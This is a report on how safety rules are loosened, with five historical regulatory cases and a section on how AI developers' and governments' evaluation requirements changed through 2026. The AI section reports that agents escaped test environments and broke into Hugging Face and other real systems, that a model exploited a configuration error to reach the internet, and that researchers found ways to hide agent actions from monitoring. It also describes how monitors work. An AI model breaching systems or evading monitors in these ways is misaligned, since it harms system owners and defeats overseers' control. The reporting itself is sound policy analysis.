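An expensive safety rule does less damage if regulators can correct it later. Governments have relaxed important rules on genetic engineering, beef, blood donation and a psychiatric drug, although Devanney and Crawford think such corrections are very rare. The first easing took from two and a half years to about three decades. In each case officials could change the rule without new legislation and kept some other safeguard in place.

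### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying a dangerous gene might escape and cause an epidemic. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set a level of laboratory containment for each type of experiment. The riskiest permitted experiments required a P4 laboratory, the kind used for the deadliest viruses.

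Fredrickson, the NIH director, chose guidelines over regulations for recombinant DNA research partly because the NIH could revise guidelines more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines bound institutions that took federal money for this research. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the field, but none passed, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* gives the success of the guidelines as one reason.

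Even so, the first major revision took two and a half years. The 1976 guidelines included no procedure for revising them, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the struggle ended in December 1978.

The main new evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign genes was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. European biologists also pressed for looser rules and worked closely with the NIH. The 1978 revision adopted most of their recommendations. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the revision also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions, a kind of concession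 that critics of the linear no-threshold model have never won.

The NIH soon relaxed its rules for K-12 further. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (1982). In 1980 the NIH stopped requiring many of the scientists who used it to report the details of their experiments, and asked them to notify a local safety committee instead. It lowered the containment requirements that November. In July 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt K-12 work, after representatives of the local committees had asked for a change.

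The scientists whose work the guidelines restricted had unusual influence, because the NIH relied on panels of scientists for advice. Some also found ways around the rules. Rival teams trying to clone the natural human gene for insulin needed a P4 laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Herbert Boyer, a founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene.

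According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had "proven to be generally safe" by 1982, so the looser rules seem to have done little harm. Nobody had the experience that justified dropping the original precautions when they were adopted in 1976, so the later safety record doesn't make them a mistake.

The NIH committee then turned to experiments that put new genes into patients. The field came under greater scrutiny after a patient died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999. According to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, the NIH narrowed the committee's role in 2016, after an expert review concluded that the committee needed to examine only truly novel trials. This history fits Hanson's observation that people tighten rules after a disaster, but not the stronger claim that the rules then stay tight.

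### Japan's cattle tests

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. It spreads when cattle eat feed made from infected animals, and people who eat infected tissue can develop a fatal brain disease. Japan found its first case in September 2001, and in October it began testing all cattle slaughtered for food. It also banned the feed that spread the disease and ordered slaughterhouses to burn the riskiest tissues, such as the brain and spinal cord.

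Testing the youngest cattle for BSE could achieve very little. Kumagai, Daikai and Onodera (2019), in *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, describe British experiments in which calves ate a gram of infected brain. Researchers found no sign of the disease in the animals' brains 42 months later and first detected it at 44 months. An animal infected as a calf and slaughtered at 20 months would therefore almost certainly pass the test. Japan found two cases in cattle aged 21 and 23 months, but these animals had about a thousandth of the usual amount of the abnormal protein, and their brain tissue did not infect specially bred mice.

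Japanese slaughterhouses tested 9,818,623 cattle between October 2001 and September 2009 and found 21 infected, or about one in 470,000, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. In 2005, after a risk assessment by the country's Food Safety Commission, the ministry exempted cattle aged 20 months or less from testing. The trade news service eFeedLink (2005) reported that the government was under pressure from the United States, which wanted to resume beef exports to Japan.

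This relaxation changed almost nothing at first. Every local government went on testing all its cattle, and the central government paid for the tests for up to three more years. In 2007 the ministry told local governments to stop, but it withdrew the instruction after two Communist members of parliament objected, according to the party's newspaper, Akahata (*Do not end state subsidy for BSE tests on all cattle*, 2007). When the subsidy of about 200 million yen a year ended in 2008, local governments paid for the tests themselves.

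Prefectures wanted to reassure people who bought local beef. If shoppers regard untested beef as dangerous, a prefecture that stops testing while others continue will lose sales, even if its officials know the tests are useless. Explaining the science helped only partly. In a survey reported in The Cattle Site's *Japan Continues BSE Testing For all Cattle* (2008), 46% of respondents accepted testing only older cattle after hearing the scientific explanation.

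In 2013 the health ministry raised the minimum age for mandatory testing first to 30 months and then to 48, and asked the 75 local governments that still tested every animal to stop together. Chiba was the last prefecture to agree, according to The Japan Times' *Blanket tests for mad cow disease will end Sunday* (2013). The health minister said the tests had been significant "for removing the people's insecurity". Blanket testing had lasted almost 12 years, nearly eight of them after the national requirement to test every animal ended.

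Japan stopped testing healthy cattle for BSE altogether in April 2017. Kumagai and colleagues report that the most recently born animal found to have the disease there was born in January 2002, soon after the feed ban. Testing fewer animals will find fewer cases, so the lack of new cases is weaker evidence after 2017 than before. But Japan still tests cattle that show symptoms and older cattle that die on farms, which are the most likely to have the disease.

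### Blood donation

In 1982 doctors in the United States diagnosed AIDS in people who had received blood transfusions. Blood services in many countries responded by refusing donations from any man who had ever had sex with another man. They had no test for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, until 1985, and most kept the permanent ban long after that.

One reason authorities were reluctant to relax blood donor rules was that they had been too slow to protect the blood supply in the first place. Their delays caused thousands of preventable infections, and official inquiries in France, Japan and Britain later blamed them, according to *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*. An official who remembers those inquiries will hesitate to relax a rule that might have prevented the infections.

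What changed most was the quality of the tests. A test misses a donor who caught the virus too recently, during what specialists call the *window period*. For men who don't wait before donating, the risk is roughly:

*chance that an infected donation passes = yearly infection rate × window period in days ÷ 365*

Suppose 1 in 1,000 potential donors catches HIV each year. If the test has a window period of 60 days, during which it misses new infections, about 1 in 6,100 donations would be infected and pass. *Willingness and eligibility to donate blood under 12-month and 3-month deferral policies* gives a window of about nine days for the modern test, which lowers the figure to about 1 in 41,000. A waiting period removes most of the remaining risk, since the test detects infections older than nine days. Waiting three months instead of twelve makes little difference, unless donors misremember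 or conceal when they last had sex.

New Zealand introduced a ten-year waiting period for blood donation by men who have sex with men in 1998, and in 2000 Australia became the first country to apply a 12-month period nationally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to 12 months in 2015 and to three months in 2020, when the pandemic had cut donations. In 2023 it replaced the waiting period with questions about recent sexual behaviour for all donors, regardless of sex or orientation.

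*Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy* explains that these changes came in response to complaints that the old rules were discriminatory and unscientific. Blood services had their own reason to listen, because an overly strict ban can leave hospitals short of blood. The excluded men were easy to identify and had organisations to represent them, unlike the customers who pay for a nuclear plant's shielding.

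An Australian assessment found no evidence that the 12-month rule increased the risk of HIV from transfusions, and assessments in Britain, Canada and the United States reached similar conclusions, according to *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion*. These assessments cover the move from a permanent ban to the 12-month rule. The later move to individual questions relies more heavily on the test and on honest answers, so it needs its own assessment.

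### Clozapine

Clozapine is an antipsychotic that often works for people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In rare cases it destroys so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection can be fatal. After its launch in Finland in the 1970s, at least 17 patients developed this condition and eight died. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 but required weekly blood tests for as long as a patient took it.

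The FDA relaxed the schedule in 1998 and 2005, so that patients needed only monthly tests after a year. In 2015 it lowered the blood count at which doctors had to stop treatment, but it also approved a single national programme, known as a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacists could not dispense the drug without checking the patient's blood results.

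Patients, families, pharmacists and psychiatrists ran a "long and determined" campaign against the programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). They argued that the paperwork kept people from a drug they needed. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 20% and 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from clozapine, but fewer than 10% generally receive it in the United States.

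The FDA reviewed 20 years of data from several health systems and consulted its outside advisers in November 2024. It announced the end of the programme in February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. In its safety notice, the FDA (2025) said that the risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero, and it still recommends the same blood tests. But it found that doctors understand the risk better than they did in 1989, and that the drug's label gives enough protection without the programme.

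This case comes closest to the relaxation that critics of ALARA want, because it depended more on the burden of the rule than on new evidence that the hazard was small. It was easier to justify than weaker radiation rules would be, because the patients who bear the added risk get most of the benefit, while nuclear workers would not.

Nobody has yet published figures on whether more patients have been harmed. Preusch and colleagues studied prescription records from 62 US healthcare organisations. The average rate of new prescriptions rose from 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before the announcement to 15.0 afterwards, with no sudden jump. The average number of new patients fell from 154 a month to 140, but the rate rose because the number of eligible patients in the database fell faster. Part of the increase may therefore reflect changes in the records.

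Harm late in treatment seems rare. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a national study, found only two cases of the most severe form of neutropenia in 11,361 patient-years of treatment after the second year. The effects on new patients, who face the greatest risk, will depend on whether doctors keep ordering the early tests now that pharmacists no longer check them.

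### The Delaney clause

Congress made one safety rule much harder to relax by writing it into a statute. The Delaney clause of 1958 forbids the FDA from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The agency may not consider how small the risk is or what good the additive does.

The clause became stricter even though its wording didn't change. Scientists tested more chemicals on animals, and as chemists learned to measure parts per billion instead of parts per million, they found traces of chemicals in food that had seemed free of them. Congress had to make exceptions itself. In 1962 it allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to livestock if no residue could be found in the meat. In 1977 it blocked the FDA from banning the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder tumours in rats. Later research showed that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people.

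The FDA tried to create an exception of its own in the 1980s, when it approved two dyes on the grounds that their risks were trivial. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the version of the clause for colourings allowed no exception, however small the risk. In 1992 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it, and replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

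The rest of the clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. This meets the definition of a ratchet, because once an additive has caused cancer in an animal, evidence that it is harmless to people can't preserve its approval.

### What the relaxed rules had in common

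The table compares the five rules on features that might explain why some were easier to relax.

| Rule | Can researchers measure the harm? | Who organised against it? | Did change need legislation? | Could it ease in steps? | Time to first easing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Partly, by experiment | Scientists | No | Yes | 2.5 years |
| Japan's cattle tests | Yes | Mainly US beef exporters | No | Yes | 4 years on paper, 12 in practice |
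| US blood-donation ban | Yes | Excluded men | No | Yes | About 30 years |
| US clozapine monitoring | Yes | Patients, families and psychiatrists | No | Yes | 9 years |
| Delaney clause | Not at small doses | Food and pesticide companies | Yes | Only by exception | 4 years for livestock drugs, 38 for pesticides |

The Delaney clause differs most clearly from the other cases because relaxing it required legislation. Organised opposition wasn't enough to get a standard relaxed, since pesticide makers had money and influence and still waited decades. Domestic opposition wasn't always necessary either, as Japanese shoppers and politicians mostly wanted the cattle tests to continue.

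Relaxing the rules in steps helped because each step produced evidence for the next. Blood services could try a 12-month wait, look for new infections and then shorten it. This approach works only if researchers can detect harm in time to reverse the change. They can't do that for routine radiation doses, so a regulator who relaxed those rules in steps would have to track doses instead and use a model to estimate the harm.

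In all four successful cases, another safeguard also remained. Local committees still reviewed recombinant DNA work, the feed ban still protected cattle, laboratories still tested donated blood, and doctors still had instructions to monitor clozapine patients. The safety records from these cases are therefore much stronger evidence for removing a precaution that has become redundant than for removing one that people still depend on.

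The recombinant DNA guidelines may have eased fastest because they guarded against a harm that had never happened. The other three rules followed deaths or a confirmed case of disease, so anyone who proposed relaxing them could expect reminders of what had gone wrong. With so few cases, this is only a guess, and the scientists' influence at the NIH could explain the speed just as well.

None of these features guarantees that a standard will be relaxed. China still has a lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, according to *Time-limited deferral scenarios and blood donation intentions*, although other countries have shown that a waiting period can work. China imposed the ban after illegal blood collection in the 1990s helped spread HIV.

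### How often regulators loosen rules

Four examples show that regulators sometimes relax rules, but not how often, because a search for relaxed rules will find some even if they are very rare. A useful measure would compare the share of rules regulators loosened when they had good reason to with the share they tightened when they had good reason to. Suppose new evidence shows that 100 rules address hazards a tenth as large as regulators assumed, and another 100 address hazards ten times as large as assumed. If regulators loosen 20 of the first group and tighten 80 of the second, there is a strong ratchet, even though there are 20 examples of relaxation.

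No study appears to have measured both shares. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) provides the closest evidence. It traced 183 rules from four programmes at three US agencies, covering workplace safety, chemical testing, toxic air pollution and broadcasting. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules, making 462 revisions. More than 99% of the revisions happened outside the formal reviews that presidents and Congress have ordered since the 1970s, and many came at the request of the regulated companies.

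This finding suggests that agencies do return to rules they have issued. But a revision can make a rule stricter, looser or merely clearer, and the researchers did not report how many did each. Some revisions corrected typing errors. In another, the workplace safety agency changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction and called it a technical correction, although it turned advice into a requirement. The researchers also chose their programmes deliberately and warned against applying the results to very different agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

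Revisions to the workplace safety rules did not become noticeably more common in the two years after a new president took office. Most of the changes the researchers traced began with the agency's own concerns or with pressure from companies and other interested groups. In Executive Order 14300, by contrast, the president directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA.

### Relaxation without repeal

An agency can also relax a rule without changing its main requirement, by exempting some companies, postponing a deadline or stopping enforcement. A count of repeals alone would miss these changes. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, 22% of the revisions to workplace safety rules were stays, which suspend a requirement, and 10% were extensions of time. The Environmental Protection Agency once exempted a whole group of solvent-cleaning machines from a federal permit programme without first asking for public comments.

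Weak enforcement is even harder to count, because it leaves no published record. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is $100,000 and an inspector visits each factory once every five years. A factory that ignores the rule can expect to pay about $20,000 a year. If budget cuts reduce visits to one every fifty years, the expected fine falls to $2,000 a year, and a factory that spends $10,000 a year on compliance would save money by stopping. If factories do stop, the limit protects far fewer people even though it hasn't changed.

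Agencies sometimes stop enforcing a rule as a first step towards repealing it. In February 2025 the FDA said it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, almost four months before formally ending the programme. Patients got easier access at once, and everyone knew the change was coming. When an agency stops enforcing a rule without announcing it, only companies that know the agency's habits can take advantage.

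Quietly relaxing a bad rule can also keep it in force. The companies with the most reason to fight a rule may stop once they have an exemption, leaving smaller competitors to comply with it in full. When Congress protected saccharin, it removed the most unpopular consequence of the Delaney clause but left the clause in place. Informal relief is also less secure than repeal. A company that has relied on an inspector's tolerance may face the whole rule again after an accident or a change of government, with no new rulemaking in which to object.

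## How AI evaluation requirements have changed since 2023

Requirements to test advanced AI models for danger are about three years old, but developers and governments have already tightened or loosened many of them. Until July 2026, the two developers with the longest records loosened their own policies somewhat more often than they tightened them. Then AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, and both companies announced stricter practices afterwards. Governments have tightened requirements mainly by passing new laws, and have loosened them by cancelling, delaying or narrowing existing laws.

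### What an evaluation tests

An AI safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might ask a model to break into a well-protected computer, or check whether it would sabotage a research project and hide the evidence. A developer's safety framework sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

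OpenAI applied its framework this way in 2026. On 7 August it decided that a model called Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, Critical, and it immediately began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, so Astra needed stronger safeguards.

A model might cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with this in 2023 by combining a schedule with a safety margin. It had to test again whenever *effective compute*, the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. Each test was supposed to give a warning while the danger was still a factor of six away. If a model passed at effective compute *C*:

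*compute at the next test = 4C, which is less than 6C, the least at which the model could be dangerous*

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in ten attempts on average. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it, but one who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

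Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains that one goal was to create urgency. A company that has promised not to train a more capable model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build them quickly.

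The table sorts the main changes since then, most of them taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A change is tighter if it requires more testing, stronger safeguards or more scrutiny of the same model, and looser if it requires less.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Merely different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin or testing effort; ability to self-replicate leads to more tests, not stronger safeguards; basic security no longer covers copying a model by training on its answers | A reasoned case that the model is far from a threshold replaces tests named in advance |
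| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to design tests for the next level in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports; outside review of some reports | No pledge to pause regardless of rivals | Arguments for safety replace fixed lists of future safeguards |
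| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Reworded AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can demand outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose cuts to public reports | Narrower AI research threshold; full reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance; reports can omit the last 30 days | Several outside reviewers can share a review |

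Two of the changes in version 2.0 relaxed rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It also left out some basic techniques, such as making several attempts at a task and keeping the best. The new version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's reasons were that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. These are respectable reasons, and the US Clean Water Act has a similar exception for a plant that runs the required equipment properly but still can't meet its limit. But Anthropic made this decision itself, while the Act leaves it to officials.

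Version 2.2 narrowed Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models eight days before the company first applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address.

### The pledge to pause

The most important loosening came in version 3.0. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

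Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic must match those competitors. If two of three leading developers have excellent safeguards but the third has poor ones, neither condition holds, so the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway, Anthropic's board and trust must explicitly approve it.

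Anthropic dropped the pledge because it reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Meanwhile, the evidence on its own models was becoming more worrying. Two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

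Version 3.0 did add scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine reports on the most capable models if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. These requirements make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

### How a definition can loosen a rule

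The outside review depends on the AI research threshold, which Anthropic has rewritten repeatedly. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9²) in that time.

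Version 3.4 clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress at its previous pace. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, but other sources of progress weaken, so that growth would fall to threefold without AI tools and stays at ninefold with them. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened without it, since ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate.

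In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This finding compares progress with what would have happened without AI, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has crossed the threshold under the July definition. The same month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, said Anthropic had activated part of its policy, which would apply the policy rather than revise it.

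### Who can revise Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each version by the day it takes effect and list the differences from the previous one, but it can either tighten or relax the policy.

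Some of the wording discourages loosening. Anthropic promises not to weaken its protections against chemical and biological misuse over time, and to try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. These promises resemble anti-backsliding clauses, but Anthropic's board can delete them.

A company can remove a safety goal without weakening its policy. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company removed a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards in October, after concluding that it had met the goal ahead of schedule. It had built an automated system to find such flaws and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same work.

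### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and substantially revised it in April 2025. The first version rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The revision kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the revised version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

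Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above medium risk. That promise applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the contrast makes the change look larger than it was. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it had reduced the danger enough. The change therefore neither tightened nor relaxed the standard.

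Two other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI stopped treating political manipulation as a risk covered by the framework and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Fortune reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another developer had already released a similar one. To make any such adjustment, OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

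If OpenAI's safeguards had to block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked only 50%, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80% and still be stricter than the rival. If the rival blocked 99.9%, the clause that allows this would not require OpenAI to change anything. Anthropic's policy has a clause that works the other way. Under it, the company will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

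The 2025 revision also tightened the rules for deciding whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

### Testing after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Testing itself had become a hazard, so halting it could make people safer even though it meant fewer evaluations.

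The table lists what the two companies did next. A temporary halt doesn't change the requirements, and ending it doesn't loosen them if the developer has fixed the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Action | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Stops research runs in which advanced models can execute code or reach the internet, then reviews them one by one | Temporary halt |
| August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in training models for release | Temporary halt |
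| August | OpenAI | Requires monitoring whenever models above a set capability use tools in training or evaluations | Tighter |
| August | OpenAI | Requires stronger isolation for code that models write | Tighter |
| September | OpenAI | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Temporary halt |
| October | OpenAI | Resumes training without internet access | Tighter |
| October | Anthropic | Agrees to let METR assess its models and safety practices | Tighter |
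| November | OpenAI | Requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage | Tighter |
| November | OpenAI | Names four outside organisations to assess its safeguards | Tighter |
| November | Anthropic | Delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Temporary halt |
| November | Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Tighter |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed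 to run the models it monitors. Before July, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

Despite these precautions, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environment, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

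Some of the other measures are less strict than they appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted one of 14 days. Both companies had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered this, partly because access could expose trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will receive what each evaluation needs, sometimes including source code and training data.

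Most of these requirements are outside the companies' formal frameworks. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to include the new safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since introduced such documents and a review at each stage. Until OpenAI writes these practices into a policy with a record of changes, it could weaken them without outsiders noticing.

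### What the laws require

Legal requirements have a separate history, although they borrow from the voluntary policies. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table gives the date each change took or will take effect.

| Date | Place | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | United States | Presidential order requires reports on safety tests of the largest models | Tighter |
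| January 2025 | United States | New president revokes the order | Looser |
| July 2025 | European Union | Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act | Merely different |
| August 2025 | European Union | AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Tighter |
| January 2026 | California | SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework | Tighter |
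| 2026 | European Union | Delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses | Looser |
| 2026 | New York | Amendments narrow the RAISE Act before it takes effect | Looser |
| January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act takes effect | Tighter |
| 2028 | Illinois | SB 315's annual audits begin | Tighter |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the easiest to change. It required developers to report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Commerce Department could raise or lower that threshold. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025, without needing the agreement of a court or legislature.

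The EU AI Act is harder to repeal but includes several ways to adjust its requirements. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through simulated attacks. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or member governments object. If the Commission has designated a model as posing a systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months but must give new reasons.

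The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these legal duties. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. One exception is for a model at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, so the Code can require less testing when there is evidence of lower risk.

The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as software for selecting job applicants. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, but only if removing it doesn't reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. That condition resembles an anti-backsliding clause, but it didn't prevent the EU's legislators from amending the Act in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses on the list, and from August 2027 to August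 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The evaluation duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe any test. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. US courts also require agencies to give reasons for their decisions, but no official has to find a developer's reasons adequate. From 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, which only the legislature can adopt.

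New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law in one respect, by requiring annual audits from 2028. Each state's legislature can later tighten or relax its law.

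### Separate documents for the law

A developer can keep its legal commitments apart from its voluntary ones. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for California's SB 53, so it could loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document that California enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the laws in California and the EU. It said that practices going beyond the law would remain in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

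Critics consider the legal document the weaker of the two. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another essay by Mowshowitz, includes the complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. That would be a large gap, because some of the most serious dangers, such as sabotage of AI research, could arise before a model is released.

A national law could tighten or loosen requirements. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety rules based on models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. But according to Mowshowitz,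 an earlier draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law. A federal rule weaker than Illinois's audit requirement would tighten requirements in most states but could loosen them in Illinois if it replaced the state law.

Another proposal allows for its limits to be relaxed. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The limits could change as safeguards improve, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

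### Counting the changes

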